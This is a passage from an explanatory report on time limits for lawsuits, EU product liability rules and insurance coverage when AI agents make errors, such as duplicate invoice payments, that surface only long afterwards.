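Because of the words "should have known", the period could start before a deployer that never sampled its payments discovers the overpayments. A court might decide that a competent finance department would have noticed them by June 2025, and start the period then. That seems fair, because otherwise a deployer could extend its deadline by not checking.

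Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a short contractual deadline for suing. *Washington Supreme Court Finds One-Year Limitation Period in Construction Contract Unconscionable* (Beyerlein and Schirmer, 2022) describes a couple, the Tadychs, whose new house had uneven floors and began to shift. Their contract gave them one year from moving in to sue. The builder kept promising repairs, and they did not sue until 2017, three years after moving in. The court refused to enforce the deadline, which would have eliminated their statutory right to claim for hidden defects. The builder had written the contract, and the clause was inconspicuously placed in the middle of a warranty.

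A business deployer should not count on the same treatment, because the court stressed that the Tadychs were laypeople and left in place Washington cases that enforce such deadlines outside home building. The Tadychs' experience with the repairs is still a warning that a vendor may sincerely promise to investigate an error while the deadline approaches. A deployer should therefore ask the vendor to agree in writing to suspend the deadline during the investigation.

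### When the defendant hid the error

Section 2-725 leaves in place the separate rules that pause a limitation period, and the most useful one for a deployer covers concealment. If the vendor knew about the overpayments and hid them, a court may exclude the months in which the deployer did not know about them. In the US, the deployer usually has to show that it was reasonably diligent and that the vendor did something to mislead it. Silence is often not enough unless the vendor had a duty to speak, which is another reason to write a duty to disclose known errors into the contract.

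English law is more generous on this point. In 2006 Beverley Potter took out a loan with an insurance policy, and the lender did not tell her that over 95% of what she paid for the policy was commission. She found out in 2018, long after the usual six-year time limit had passed. The UK Supreme Court let her claim go ahead in 2023 because the lender had deliberately withheld the fact. She did not have to prove that the lender had a duty to tell her.

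England also has a special rule for hidden damage in negligence cases. Parliament passed it in 1986, after judges held that a claim over a cracked factory chimney had expired before the owner noticed the cracks. The claimant has six years from the damage to sue, or three years from when they knew or should have known of it, whichever ends later. A final deadline, called the long-stop, bars claims 15 years after the careless act even if nobody has discovered the harm, unless the defendant deliberately concealed the facts.

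The three-year period helps only when the damage stays hidden for more than three years, not for fourteen months as in the example. It also does not apply to contract claims, which expire six years after the breach. English courts, like American ones, rarely allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility for the claimant's affairs.

| Rule | When the time starts | Deadline in the example |
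|---|---|---|
| US sales law, usual period | Delivery | February 2029 |
| US sales law, contract allows one year | Delivery | February 2026, before discovery |
| US sales law, warranty of future performance | Actual or expected discovery | April 2030 at the latest |
| New York or English contract law, if the agent is a service | Each overpayment | February 2031 to March 2032 |
| English negligence law, if it allows the claim at all | Each overpayment, or discovery if that gives a later deadline | February 2031 to March 2032 |
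| New EU product liability rules | Discovery | None, because the loss is not covered |

### Why the law sets deadlines at all

Old claims are hard to judge because witnesses forget, staff leave and companies throw away records. A business that could never be sure it was free of such claims would also find it hard to set prices, buy insurance or sell itself. The Uniform Commercial Code sets a four-year limit partly because businesses normally keep their records for that long.

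The argument that evidence gets worse over time is weaker for AI agents in one way, since their logs don't become less accurate with age. Logs are usually lost because somebody deletes them, often on a schedule based on the limitation period. A longer period would give vendors a reason to keep logs longer, though the model that made the decision may no longer be available.

A deadline shorter than the time it usually takes to discover an error also removes much of the vendor's reason to prevent hidden errors. Suppose half of the errors still hidden are discovered every 14 months, the median duration of the billing frauds in the ACFE's data. If customers have one year from each error to sue, they will find about 45% of the errors in time, compared with about 91% if they have four years.

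Suppose hidden errors cost a vendor's customers $100,000 a year, and $70,000 of extra testing would prevent them all. Even if every customer that found an error in time sued and recovered its full loss, the vendor would expect to pay only $45,000 a year under the one-year deadline, so it would save money by skipping the tests. Under the four-year deadline it would expect to pay $91,000 a year, so it would run them.

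Starting the time limit at delivery weakens this incentive. If an agent makes errors evenly over a four-year subscription and all claims expire four years after delivery, a customer has only weeks to discover an error made in the last month. Customers would find only about 62% of the errors in time, so the vendor would again skip the tests.

On the same assumptions, extending the deadline from four years to ten would raise the share of errors found in time by only about 9 percentage points. More errors probably surface very late than these assumptions imply, but the calculation supports a compromise that gives claimants several years from the date of each error, and longer if the vendor hid it.

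### How the new EU rules treat software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets a different compromise for people injured by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It originally covered only products from after 9 December, and the old rules cover only products from before that date, so a product launched on 9 December itself would have fallen under neither. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date.

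To hold a manufacturer liable under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Software is now explicitly a product, and the directive's recitals, an explanatory introduction to the law, make clear that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The question of whether a hosted agent is goods therefore does not arise under these rules.

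A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an agent, even for its own use, or sells one under its own name. A deployer that only uses someone else's agent does not, at least according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) on the Austrian blog digitalhandwerk.rocks. It gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser remains responsible for errors in the letters under other laws.

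The maker of a defective component is liable too, and an AI model is presumably a component of the agent that runs on it. An injured person could then claim the full amount from either the vendor or the model provider, even without a contract with either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

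Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after they released the product. They can no longer do so if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still within their control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The vendor of a hosted agent has this control throughout, so it could hardly argue that it isn't liable for a bad update in the ninth month because the defect appeared after release.

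In the recitals to its new product liability rules, the European Union says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour as it learns should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so manufacturers have one less excuse for leaving a known fault unfixed.

Liability caps do not affect an injured person's claim, because the directive forbids both contracts and national laws from limiting it. The vendor can reduce what it owes only if the injured person was also at fault. It cannot do so by arguing that the deployer should have checked the agent's work.

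### Evidence under the directive

Someone harmed by an agent's old decision will rarely have the records of it. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within reason and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Under the recitals, this includes a product that cannot log its own operation when the law requires it to. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The manufacturer can still try to rebut any of these presumptions.

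The duty to disclose helps claimants less when an error is discovered late. It covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that routinely deleted its logs years earlier has no logs to hand over and may not face the presumption. The claimant would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that is short compared with the time people have to claim, and lawmakers have delayed a core part of the act.

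### Three, ten and 25 years

An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Requiring all three helps people harmed by AI agents, who may notice the harm long before they learn that software caused it.

The claim expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. According to the recitals, holding manufacturers liable forever would be unreasonable because products age and safety standards rise.

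The 25-year limit applies when an injury is slow to appear, not when an error is slow to be discovered, which could matter for AI agents. Suppose an agent that came onto the market in January 2027 deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record that March. If a hospital injures the patient by giving them penicillin in 2033, the patient can sue the agent's manufacturer within three years of working out what happened, but no later than January 2037. If the patient first gets penicillin in 2038, the claim will have expired before the injury. The 25-year limit would not apply on the directive's wording, because the penicillin caused the injury immediately.

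The old directive, from 1985, has the same ten-year limit but no extension. EU Law Analysis (2025) describes a case in which a claimant with a progressive illness sued the drug maker Sanofi, and the EU's highest court considered whether the limit denied people like her an effective remedy. According to Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive*, the court defended the limit, reasoning that liability without fault is already a heavier burden than ordinary liability and could hold back new technology if it had no end date. Claimants can stop the ten-year period from running by starting proceedings early, for example by asking for a declaration that the manufacturer is liable, but this helps only those who know that something is wrong.

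A software update starts a new ten-year period only if it substantially modifies the product, which then counts as a new one. Replacing the model inside an agent could be a substantial modification if it changes how the agent performs and increases the risk. A vendor might reply that it had foreseen such changes in its original risk assessment, which can keep them from counting as substantial. Even if a new period started, it would probably not help someone harmed by an error that the older version had already made.

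Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new directive. Without such a change, an agent on sale since 2025 may stay under the old rules. A deployer or customer may find it difficult to tell when the new rules began to apply.

### Why a business with overpaid invoices gains little

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says the directive makes sellers of AI agents liable for injuries to people and the destruction of private data, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the resulting losses.

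The deployer's claim in the invoice example would fail for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and the deployer is a company. Its loss is purely financial, and the recitals exclude such losses unless they follow from an injury or from covered damage to property or data. Corruption of the ledger would not help the claim, because the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. The agent came onto the market in 2025, so the new rules probably do not apply to it. Finally, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people can expect, and it is hard to call an agent unsafe for paying the wrong price.

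Individuals can fall outside the rules too. The law professor whose agent deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes would get nothing for them, because they were work files. Files used even partly for work are also excluded, although a laptop used for both work and private life is covered. A person who loses private photographs can claim the cost of restoring them, but if there is a free backup, they have usually suffered no loss that the directive covers.

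Borrowers like Wells Fargo's would also have trouble claiming. The recitals exclude purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan modification, as well as discrimination. A borrower who developed a medically recognised illness because of the refusal might claim for the illness and the income lost through it, if a court accepted that a faulty calculation made the software unsafe. That would be a difficult case, and the borrower probably could not recover the lost equity in the house.

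A business may occasionally be able to use the directive by taking over someone else's claim. If the hospital compensated the patient with the penicillin allergy, it could acquire the patient's rights against the agent's manufacturer. This might not free the hospital from the liability cap in its own contract, because the ban on such limits protects the injured person, and the vendor would argue that the hospital is not an injured person.

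### Which countries are ready

EU countries must bring the rules into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafted laws. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany has since adopted its law, which covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. The Bundestag passed it on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but on 4 December digitalhandwerk.rocks found no government bill in parliament.

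The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies. In a country that is late putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot sue a vendor under the directive itself. They have to sue under the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, and they may have a claim against the state for the delay.

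A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. EU countries have little freedom to vary the rules, but they may restrict this defence. Finland does not allow it, and Germany allows it except for genetic engineering. The defence is probably weak for agents that damage records over many rounds of work, because researchers have published tests that reveal such damage, and it does not matter whether the vendor ran them.

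### Other laws and rulings on agents

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered companies as well as individuals. Its most useful provision for errors found late would have let courts order companies to preserve and disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. An invoice agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, and the deployer's dispute with its vendor is mainly about their contract, which the proposal did not address. People wrongly refused a loan by an AI system lost more from the withdrawal than deployers of invoice agents did. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

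Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains. A vendor that can no longer explain an old decision might otherwise try that defence. But the law does not extend any deadline, and defendants can still dispute what caused the loss. The vendor in the invoice example would rely on its contract in any case.

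In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that it was possible to claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation and discovered the error quickly because the airline refused the refund. Someone who learns of an agent's error years later may have no such proof. The ruling also concerned only the airline's duty to its customer, so a deployer that has to pay a customer in this way must still rely on its contract to recover the money from the vendor.

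*Mobley v. Workday* could make vendors directly liable to people who are not their customers. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Rejected applicants usually cannot tell that software caused the rejection, let alone that it treats other people the same way, but US law gives most of them only 180 or 300 days to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In 2025 the judge allowed older applicants rejected since September 2020 to be invited to join the case, which might help people who would never have found the pattern alone. Because the case concerns discrimination, it offers little help to a company that has overpaid its suppliers.

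In the autumn of 2026, senior figures in and around the Trump administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, argued that existing liability law would make AI safer more effectively than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that on 9 October the president's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not specify a penalty. The warning followed the disclosure of a breach involving Anthropic, and it is unclear whether an agent that overpays suppliers without anyone noticing would count as an incident. Eastland also notes that there are few precedents on how careful AI developers must be, or on how they share responsibility with the businesses that use their systems. Relying on existing law also means keeping its deadlines, including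 a contract's one-year limit, which can expire before the customer knows they have a reason to sue.

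## Insurance for errors that are claimed in a later year

A deployer that sues in time can still go unpaid if its vendor has no money. Vendors buy insurance partly for that reason, but a policy usually lasts only a year. If errors happen evenly through the year, one that stays hidden for three months has a one in four chance of surfacing after a renewal date, and one that stays hidden for a year or more is certain to. The insurer can change its terms at each renewal. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* warns businesses that AI losses covered today may not be covered after the next renewal.

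### Whose loss the policy covers

Insurance can cover the buyer's own losses or claims that others make against the buyer. In the invoice example, the net loss of $760,000 is the deployer's own, and its usual policies are unlikely to cover it. A crime policy covers theft, but a supplier overpaid by mistake has not stolen the money. Cyber policies usually cover security incidents and breaches of personal data, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and an AI system's wrong output is neither. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* advises buyers to check whether their policy wording still applies when their own AI causes the loss without an attacker.

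The deployer's best hope of compensation is the vendor's errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that the vendor's service caused someone else financial loss. The insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes, which the contract caps at $240,000, so the deployer would receive no more than that even if the vendor had a $5 million policy.

A deployer that gets around the cap by proving fraud may lose the insurance, because these policies commonly exclude fraud. AIG gave this reason for refusing to pay Conduent.

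### Which year's policy responds

In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Zorz (2026) interviews David Halbreich, who represents policyholders at the law firm Reed Smith. Halbreich finds that clients are most often mistaken about when their insurance applies. They discuss the two main types of policy. An occurrence policy covers harm that happened during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later, while a claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy period, even if the error is older.

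Occurrence policies are therefore much better suited to errors discovered late. But businesses mostly buy them for general liability, which covers injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation, and seldom covers purely financial loss. E&O policies are typically claims-made, so a vendor needs suitable cover when the deployer makes a claim, not just when the agent makes the mistake.

A claims-made policy may also have a retroactive date, and the insurer does not cover errors made before that date. If the vendor first bought insurance in June 2025 with a retroactive date of 1 June, it would have no cover for the overpayments from February to May.

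Two other arrangements can extend the cover. An extended reporting period, or tail, gives the vendor more time after the policy ends to report claims, but only for errors made before it ended. With a notice of circumstances, the vendor warns the insurer that a claim may be coming. If the policy allows such notices and a claim follows, the insurer treats the claim as if it had arrived on the day of the warning. The vendor usually has to describe a specific problem and say who might claim, so a general warning that its agents sometimes make mistakes is not enough.

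### How both of the vendor's insurers can refuse

Suppose the vendor had an E&O policy for 2025 and renewed it on 1 January 2026. The 2025 policy did not mention AI, but the 2026 policy excludes claims arising from AI. In April 2026 the deployer finds the overpayments and demands $240,000.

The vendor cannot use the 2025 policy, because it reported no claim or warning before the policy expired on 31 December. The agent made $1.1 million of the $1.4 million in overpayments during 2025, but cover under a claims-made policy depends on when the claim is made. The claim falls within the 2026 policy period, but that policy's AI exclusion rules it out. The vendor therefore has no insurance for this claim, even though it paid for both policies and the insurer applied them correctly. If the deployer had found the error and claimed four months earlier, in December 2025, the 2025 policy would have applied.

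The vendor bears the cost of this gap if it can afford to pay the $240,000 itself. If it can't, the deployer does.

An earlier complaint could complicate the timing. Suppose that in November 2025 the deployer emailed the vendor's support desk about one duplicate payment and asked for its money back. If the vendor forwarded the email to its insurer, the whole dispute might count as a 2025 claim, and the exclusion would not apply. But if the support desk refunded the money and closed the ticket, the vendor could lose cover under both policies, even without an AI exclusion. The insurer could argue that the claim began in 2025, too early for the second policy, and that the vendor reported it too late for the first. Courts can define a claim broadly, as one did when it treated the state's investigation of Conduent as a claim.

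### What would have closed the gap

The table shows the insurance the vendor could have arranged and how much of the $1.4 million in overpayments it would have covered. The contract would still have limited the payment to $240,000.

| Arrangement | What it required | Overpayments within cover |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of circumstances under the 2025 policy | Somebody at the vendor knew of the fault by 31 December 2025 | At least $1.1 million |
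| One-year extended reporting period on the 2025 policy | The insurer agreed to add it | $1.1 million, or possibly nothing |
| AI exclusion only for errors made from 2026 onwards | The vendor negotiated it at renewal | $1.1 million |
| AI policy from January 2026 with a retroactive date of 1 February 2025 | An insurer accepted responsibility for past errors | $1.4 million |
| AI policy from January 2026 with a retroactive date of 1 January 2026 | An insurer accepted only new errors | $300,000 |

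A notice of circumstances usually costs nothing, but the vendor cannot give one for an error it doesn't know about. A vendor that knows of an error has a good reason to give notice before the renewal, because insurance applications normally ask about known problems and an applicant that answers falsely can lose its cover. This encourages the vendor to be honest with its insurer, though not necessarily with its customers.

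The extended reporting period might not cover the claim because the overpayments continued into 2026. Halbreich describes a similar problem after mergers. The acquired company usually gets a tail policy for its past conduct, and the buyer gets a new policy for conduct after the deal. But tail policies often exclude any claim that involves later conduct, and the new policy may not cover a claim that also involves earlier conduct. An agent that makes the same mistake before and after the change can leave the vendor without cover from either policy. Zorz reports that Halbreich advises reading the two policies together and getting the insurers to agree in advance which policy will cover such claims.

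The vendor's easiest option would have been to ask for an exclusion limited to new errors. An insurer that wants to stop covering AI might accept that, since it had already agreed to cover the 2025 work if a claim arrived that year. A large vendor could also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* suggests writing a captive's policy to pay when an AI exclusion prevents the ordinary policies from paying. But the money comes from the vendor's own group, so a captive is little help to a deployer whose vendor is short of funds.

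### How AI exclusions spread in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they neither promised nor excluded cover for it. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes a description of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

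| Form | What it excludes when generative AI causes it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, under general liability insurance |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate insurance for products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the wording of CG 40 48, defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An invoice agent that runs on a language model would probably qualify even if it only approves payments, because the definition depends on what the model can do.

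The forms make little difference to the deployer in the example, because general liability insurance would not have covered its loss anyway. They could matter when an old error leads to an injury. Suppose an agent wrongly marks a lift as repaired in 2025, and the lift injures someone in 2026. Under an occurrence policy, the date of the injury decides which year's policy applies. If the 2026 policy contains CG 40 47, the business may have no cover, even though its insurance had no such exclusion when the agent made the error.

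Berkley, another American insurer, has an exclusion more relevant to financial losses. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes it as intended for directors' and officers', E&O and fiduciary liability insurance. The exclusion applies to claims based on anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed London insurers a nearly identical specimen exclusion that also applies to claims over any product or service incorporating AI.

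An AI agent vendor would get almost nothing from an E&O policy with that exclusion, so it would probably notice and object. A bookkeeping firm that uses an agent for its clients' accounts is more likely to renew without realising what it has lost. Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover by changing definitions, without adding a labelled AI exclusion.

It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many had adopted them. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Testudo, a start-up, expected 95% of insurers to adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells the cover that businesses would then need. Ropes & Gray reports that several insurers have asked regulators to approve exclusions they say they don't currently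 plan to use. These insurers could still introduce the exclusions at a later renewal, possibly with little warning.

Courts also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly, as Jones Day notes. That might help a company keep its coverage if it used AI only incidentally, but it would not help much if an AI agent made all the wrong payments.

### Lower limits for some AI losses

Other insurers have kept some AI cover but added sublimits, lower limits for particular types of loss. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that a QBE cyber policy worth up to $5 million would pay only about $250,000 for LLMjacking, in which criminals use a company's AI account at its expense. Beazley drafted wording that limits payments for AI-related regulatory breaches, but said it had not yet added it to any active policy.

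The insurance broker Assured (2026) thinks reporting on these changes was too negative. It argues that most cyber policies had not clearly covered LLMjacking, so a sublimit gives customers cover they may not have had before. QBE (2025) had announced its sublimit as new protection. Assured seems right about LLMjacking, but neither insurer's change concerns an agent that pays the wrong amount.

Brokers worry that insurers will apply sublimits to more AI losses. Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* quotes a broker who has seen one or two insurers cap their AI cover at around £250,000, while others offer the full policy limit. If a vendor's E&O policy had a $250,000 annual sublimit for all AI errors, the deployer's claim would leave $10,000 in total for all other customers affected by the same fault.

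### Policies that cover AI expressly

A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI errors. Armilla (2026), an agency that writes policies for insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation. Its policy covers other people's financial losses from inaccurate outputs, worsening performance and agents' incorrect decisions. Testudo's policy also covers other people's financial losses. In February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents, based on a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

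| Policy | What it covers | Limit | When claims must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Claims by others over model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million | Not stated in its announcement |
| Testudo, as described by Big “I” | Claims by others over generative AI errors | Not stated | During the policy period (claims-made) |
| ElevenLabs | Risks from its voice agents, such as wrong information given to a customer | Not stated in its announcement | Not stated in its announcement |

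The last column matters most for hidden errors, but the sellers say least about it. A buyer needs to know the retroactive date and whether it can add an extended reporting period. Even a policy with a $25 million limit won't pay if the deployer's claim arrives a month too late.

Whose losses a policy covers also depends on who buys it. If the deployer buys Armilla's policy, it is covered for claims by its suppliers and customers, but not for its own overpayments. If the vendor buys the policy, it covers the deployer's losses, because the deployer is then an outsider. Testudo planned to sell only to businesses that use AI, because it reasoned that ordinary technology E&O insurance already covered vendors. That reasoning gets weaker as E&O insurers add AI exclusions.

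*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has covered model drift since 2018 through aiSure, a product that supports guarantees of a model's performance. A model drifts when it becomes less accurate as the data it receives change. Cover based on measured performance could suit a slow decline better than cover triggered by a lawsuit, provided that someone keeps measuring and the deployer does not rely only on the agent's own ledger, in which the agent will appear to perform perfectly.

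Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Because most of the contracts are private, they generally counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They caution that the contracts may cover less.

Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* points out that technology E&O policies typically exclude the liability an indemnity clause creates, so better contract terms can leave a gap in coverage. Armilla gains from making this point, but a deployer whose vendor agrees to indemnify it for wrong payments should still ask whether an insurer covers that promise.

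### One fault, one claim or many

When an agent repeats an error, the insurer has to decide how many claims there are. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, expect this to be difficult with AI tools. A policy normally applies its deductible to each claim and may also have a separate limit for each claim.

Suppose the deployer's agent paid 280 invoices of $5,000 twice, a $1.4 million overpayment. The vendor owes $240,000, and its insurance policy has a $10,000 deductible. The insurer pays nothing if each duplicate payment is a separate claim, but $230,000 if they are all one claim.

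But treating errors as one claim can hurt customers when a fault is widespread. If the same fault affected 100 deployers and the vendor owed each $240,000, the total would be $24 million. A policy that paid up to $5 million for a single claim would cover an average of only $50,000 per deployer. Armilla's $25 million would cover the full amount, but Armilla describes that as an aggregate limit, so only $1 million would remain for other claims in the same period.

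### Why late claims are hard to price

An insurer has to set aside money for losses that have happened but nobody has reported yet. Suppose its customers usually report 30% of their losses in the first year, and they have reported $3 million so far. The insurer expects $10 million in total, so it needs another $7 million in reserve. If customers really report only 20% in the first year, the total will be $15 million.

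Car insurers know these percentages from decades of claims. Insurers of AI agents have almost no claims history, and an agent whose errors stay hidden looks safe at first. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI, but the survey does not show how long the errors took to surface.

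Claims-made policies largely solve the problem for the insurer. Few new claims can arrive after the policy year ends, so the insurer can keep a much smaller reserve. The vendor bears the risk that a claim will come after its cover has changed.

Armilla's chief executive says the company can estimate how likely a model is to fail by examining the model itself, without years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). This should help with errors that show up in tests. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests before the company got its insurance. Even if an agent passed every one of that many tests, its true failure rate could be about 0.05%. At that rate, an agent processing 500,000 invoices a month would make more than 250 mistakes a month. It might also make mistakes that no short test would reveal, such as those that build up over repeated work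 on the same records.

Losses that many customers can have at once are even harder to insure. Insurance normally works because customers have losses in different years. If a model provider's update introduces a fault, every agent that runs on the model may start making the same mistake.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why signing up more customers does not remove this risk. If q is the chance of a shared fault, the variance of the average loss per customer never falls below

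q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a year with the fault − average loss in an ordinary year)²

Suppose the average customer loses $1,000 in an ordinary year and $100,000 in a year with a shared fault, and that 2% of years have one. The expected annual loss is $2,980 per customer. An insurer with 10,000 customers could charge double that and collect about $60 million, but in the bad year it would owe $1 billion. Doubling the number of customers would double both amounts.

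If a fault stays hidden for fourteen months, the insurer will probably renew most of the affected policies at the old price, because it has seen no claims. When one customer finds the fault and the news spreads, the rest may all claim within weeks, so over a year of losses can fall in a single policy period.

Leung and colleagues regard this dependence on a few model providers as the only new obstacle to insurance among the AI risks they examine. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but would struggle to price a provider's mistake that affects many companies. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Insurers can respond by lowering coverage limits, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or excluding the risk.

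### Pricing from an agent's log

Xu and colleagues propose basing the price of insurance on what an agent does, as recorded in its log. They argue that insurers should not charge one price per product, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very costly in a finance department. The insured unit is an episode, which combines one customer, one task and the agent's recorded actions.

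Their method scores each action, mainly by how hard it is to undo. Reading a file scores 0, editing a file that has a version history scores 0.1, and completing a payment scores 0.9. The method multiplies this by a weighted total of other factors, such as how far the damage could spread and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused it. It then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the loss that the customer could claim. The premium is

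P = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer chooses θ and λ, which determine how much it charges above the expected loss. In one example, a coding agent changes a company's live database without a trial run. The expected loss is $6,453, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administration charge, the premium is $12,324. The researchers assume that a software company can have someone review an episode for about $80, so a review before the change would usually be better value than the insurance.

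They tested the pricing on a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes. The average pricing error was $17,700 with one price per product and $569 with their method. They also tested controls on 1,000 real logs from coding agents. Reviewing or restricting the riskiest 18.8% of episodes cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. More accurate prices alone did not reduce losses.

The researchers used no real insurance claims because there is no history of settled claims over AI agents yet. They calculated the losses from their own rules and checked their scale against 31 public cases. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible but does not confirm the dollar amounts.

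The fall to $569 is also less impressive than it looks, because the simulation used a hidden failure rate to set both the expected loss and the actions in the log, which guaranteed that the log would be informative. Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 of them, the score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method would probably miss most of the errors in the invoice example. It scores payments as riskier than file reads, but a correct $5,000 payment and a mistaken $5,000 payment look the same in the log and get the same score. It can also miss the risk when an agent fails to do something. The agent in the law firm test never opened the document that would have revealed its mistake, and an unopened document adds nothing to the score.

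Low scores for reversible actions are also a problem, because how reversible an action is depends on how likely someone is to notice the mistake in time. A ledger entry is easy to correct on the day an agent makes it, but after fourteen months the company may have closed its accounts and the supplier may have gone out of business. The method also prices each episode separately, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that combining risk across sessions would need further work. An insurer could improve the method by checking a random sample of old payments against the original contracts and adjusting the scores to match the errors it finds.

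### Whether insurers make agents more reliable

AIUC combines standards, audits and insurance, with prices that reflect how safe an agent is, Fortune (2025) reports. This is meant to encourage vendors to make their agents safer to get lower premiums. Some insurers also require companies to disclose how they govern their AI before getting cover, according to Ropes & Gray. Hopkins suggested that insurers ask applicants, among other things, who would check the AI's output and what qualifications those people had.

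There is some precedent in cyber insurance, where the evidence suggests that insurers influence their customers' security, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. But companies usually discover ransomware when it locks their computers, so insurers soon learn which precautions work, while with hidden errors they may have to wait years to learn this.

The opposing worry is that a vendor will take less care when an insurer pays for its failures. Suppose $70,000 of testing would prevent $100,000 of expected claims. An uninsured vendor would pay for the tests. If insurance covers 80% of each claim, the tests save the vendor only $20,000 in claims, so it will skip them unless they also cut its premium by more than $50,000. The insurer will cut the premium that much only if it can see that the vendor did the tests and believes they work.

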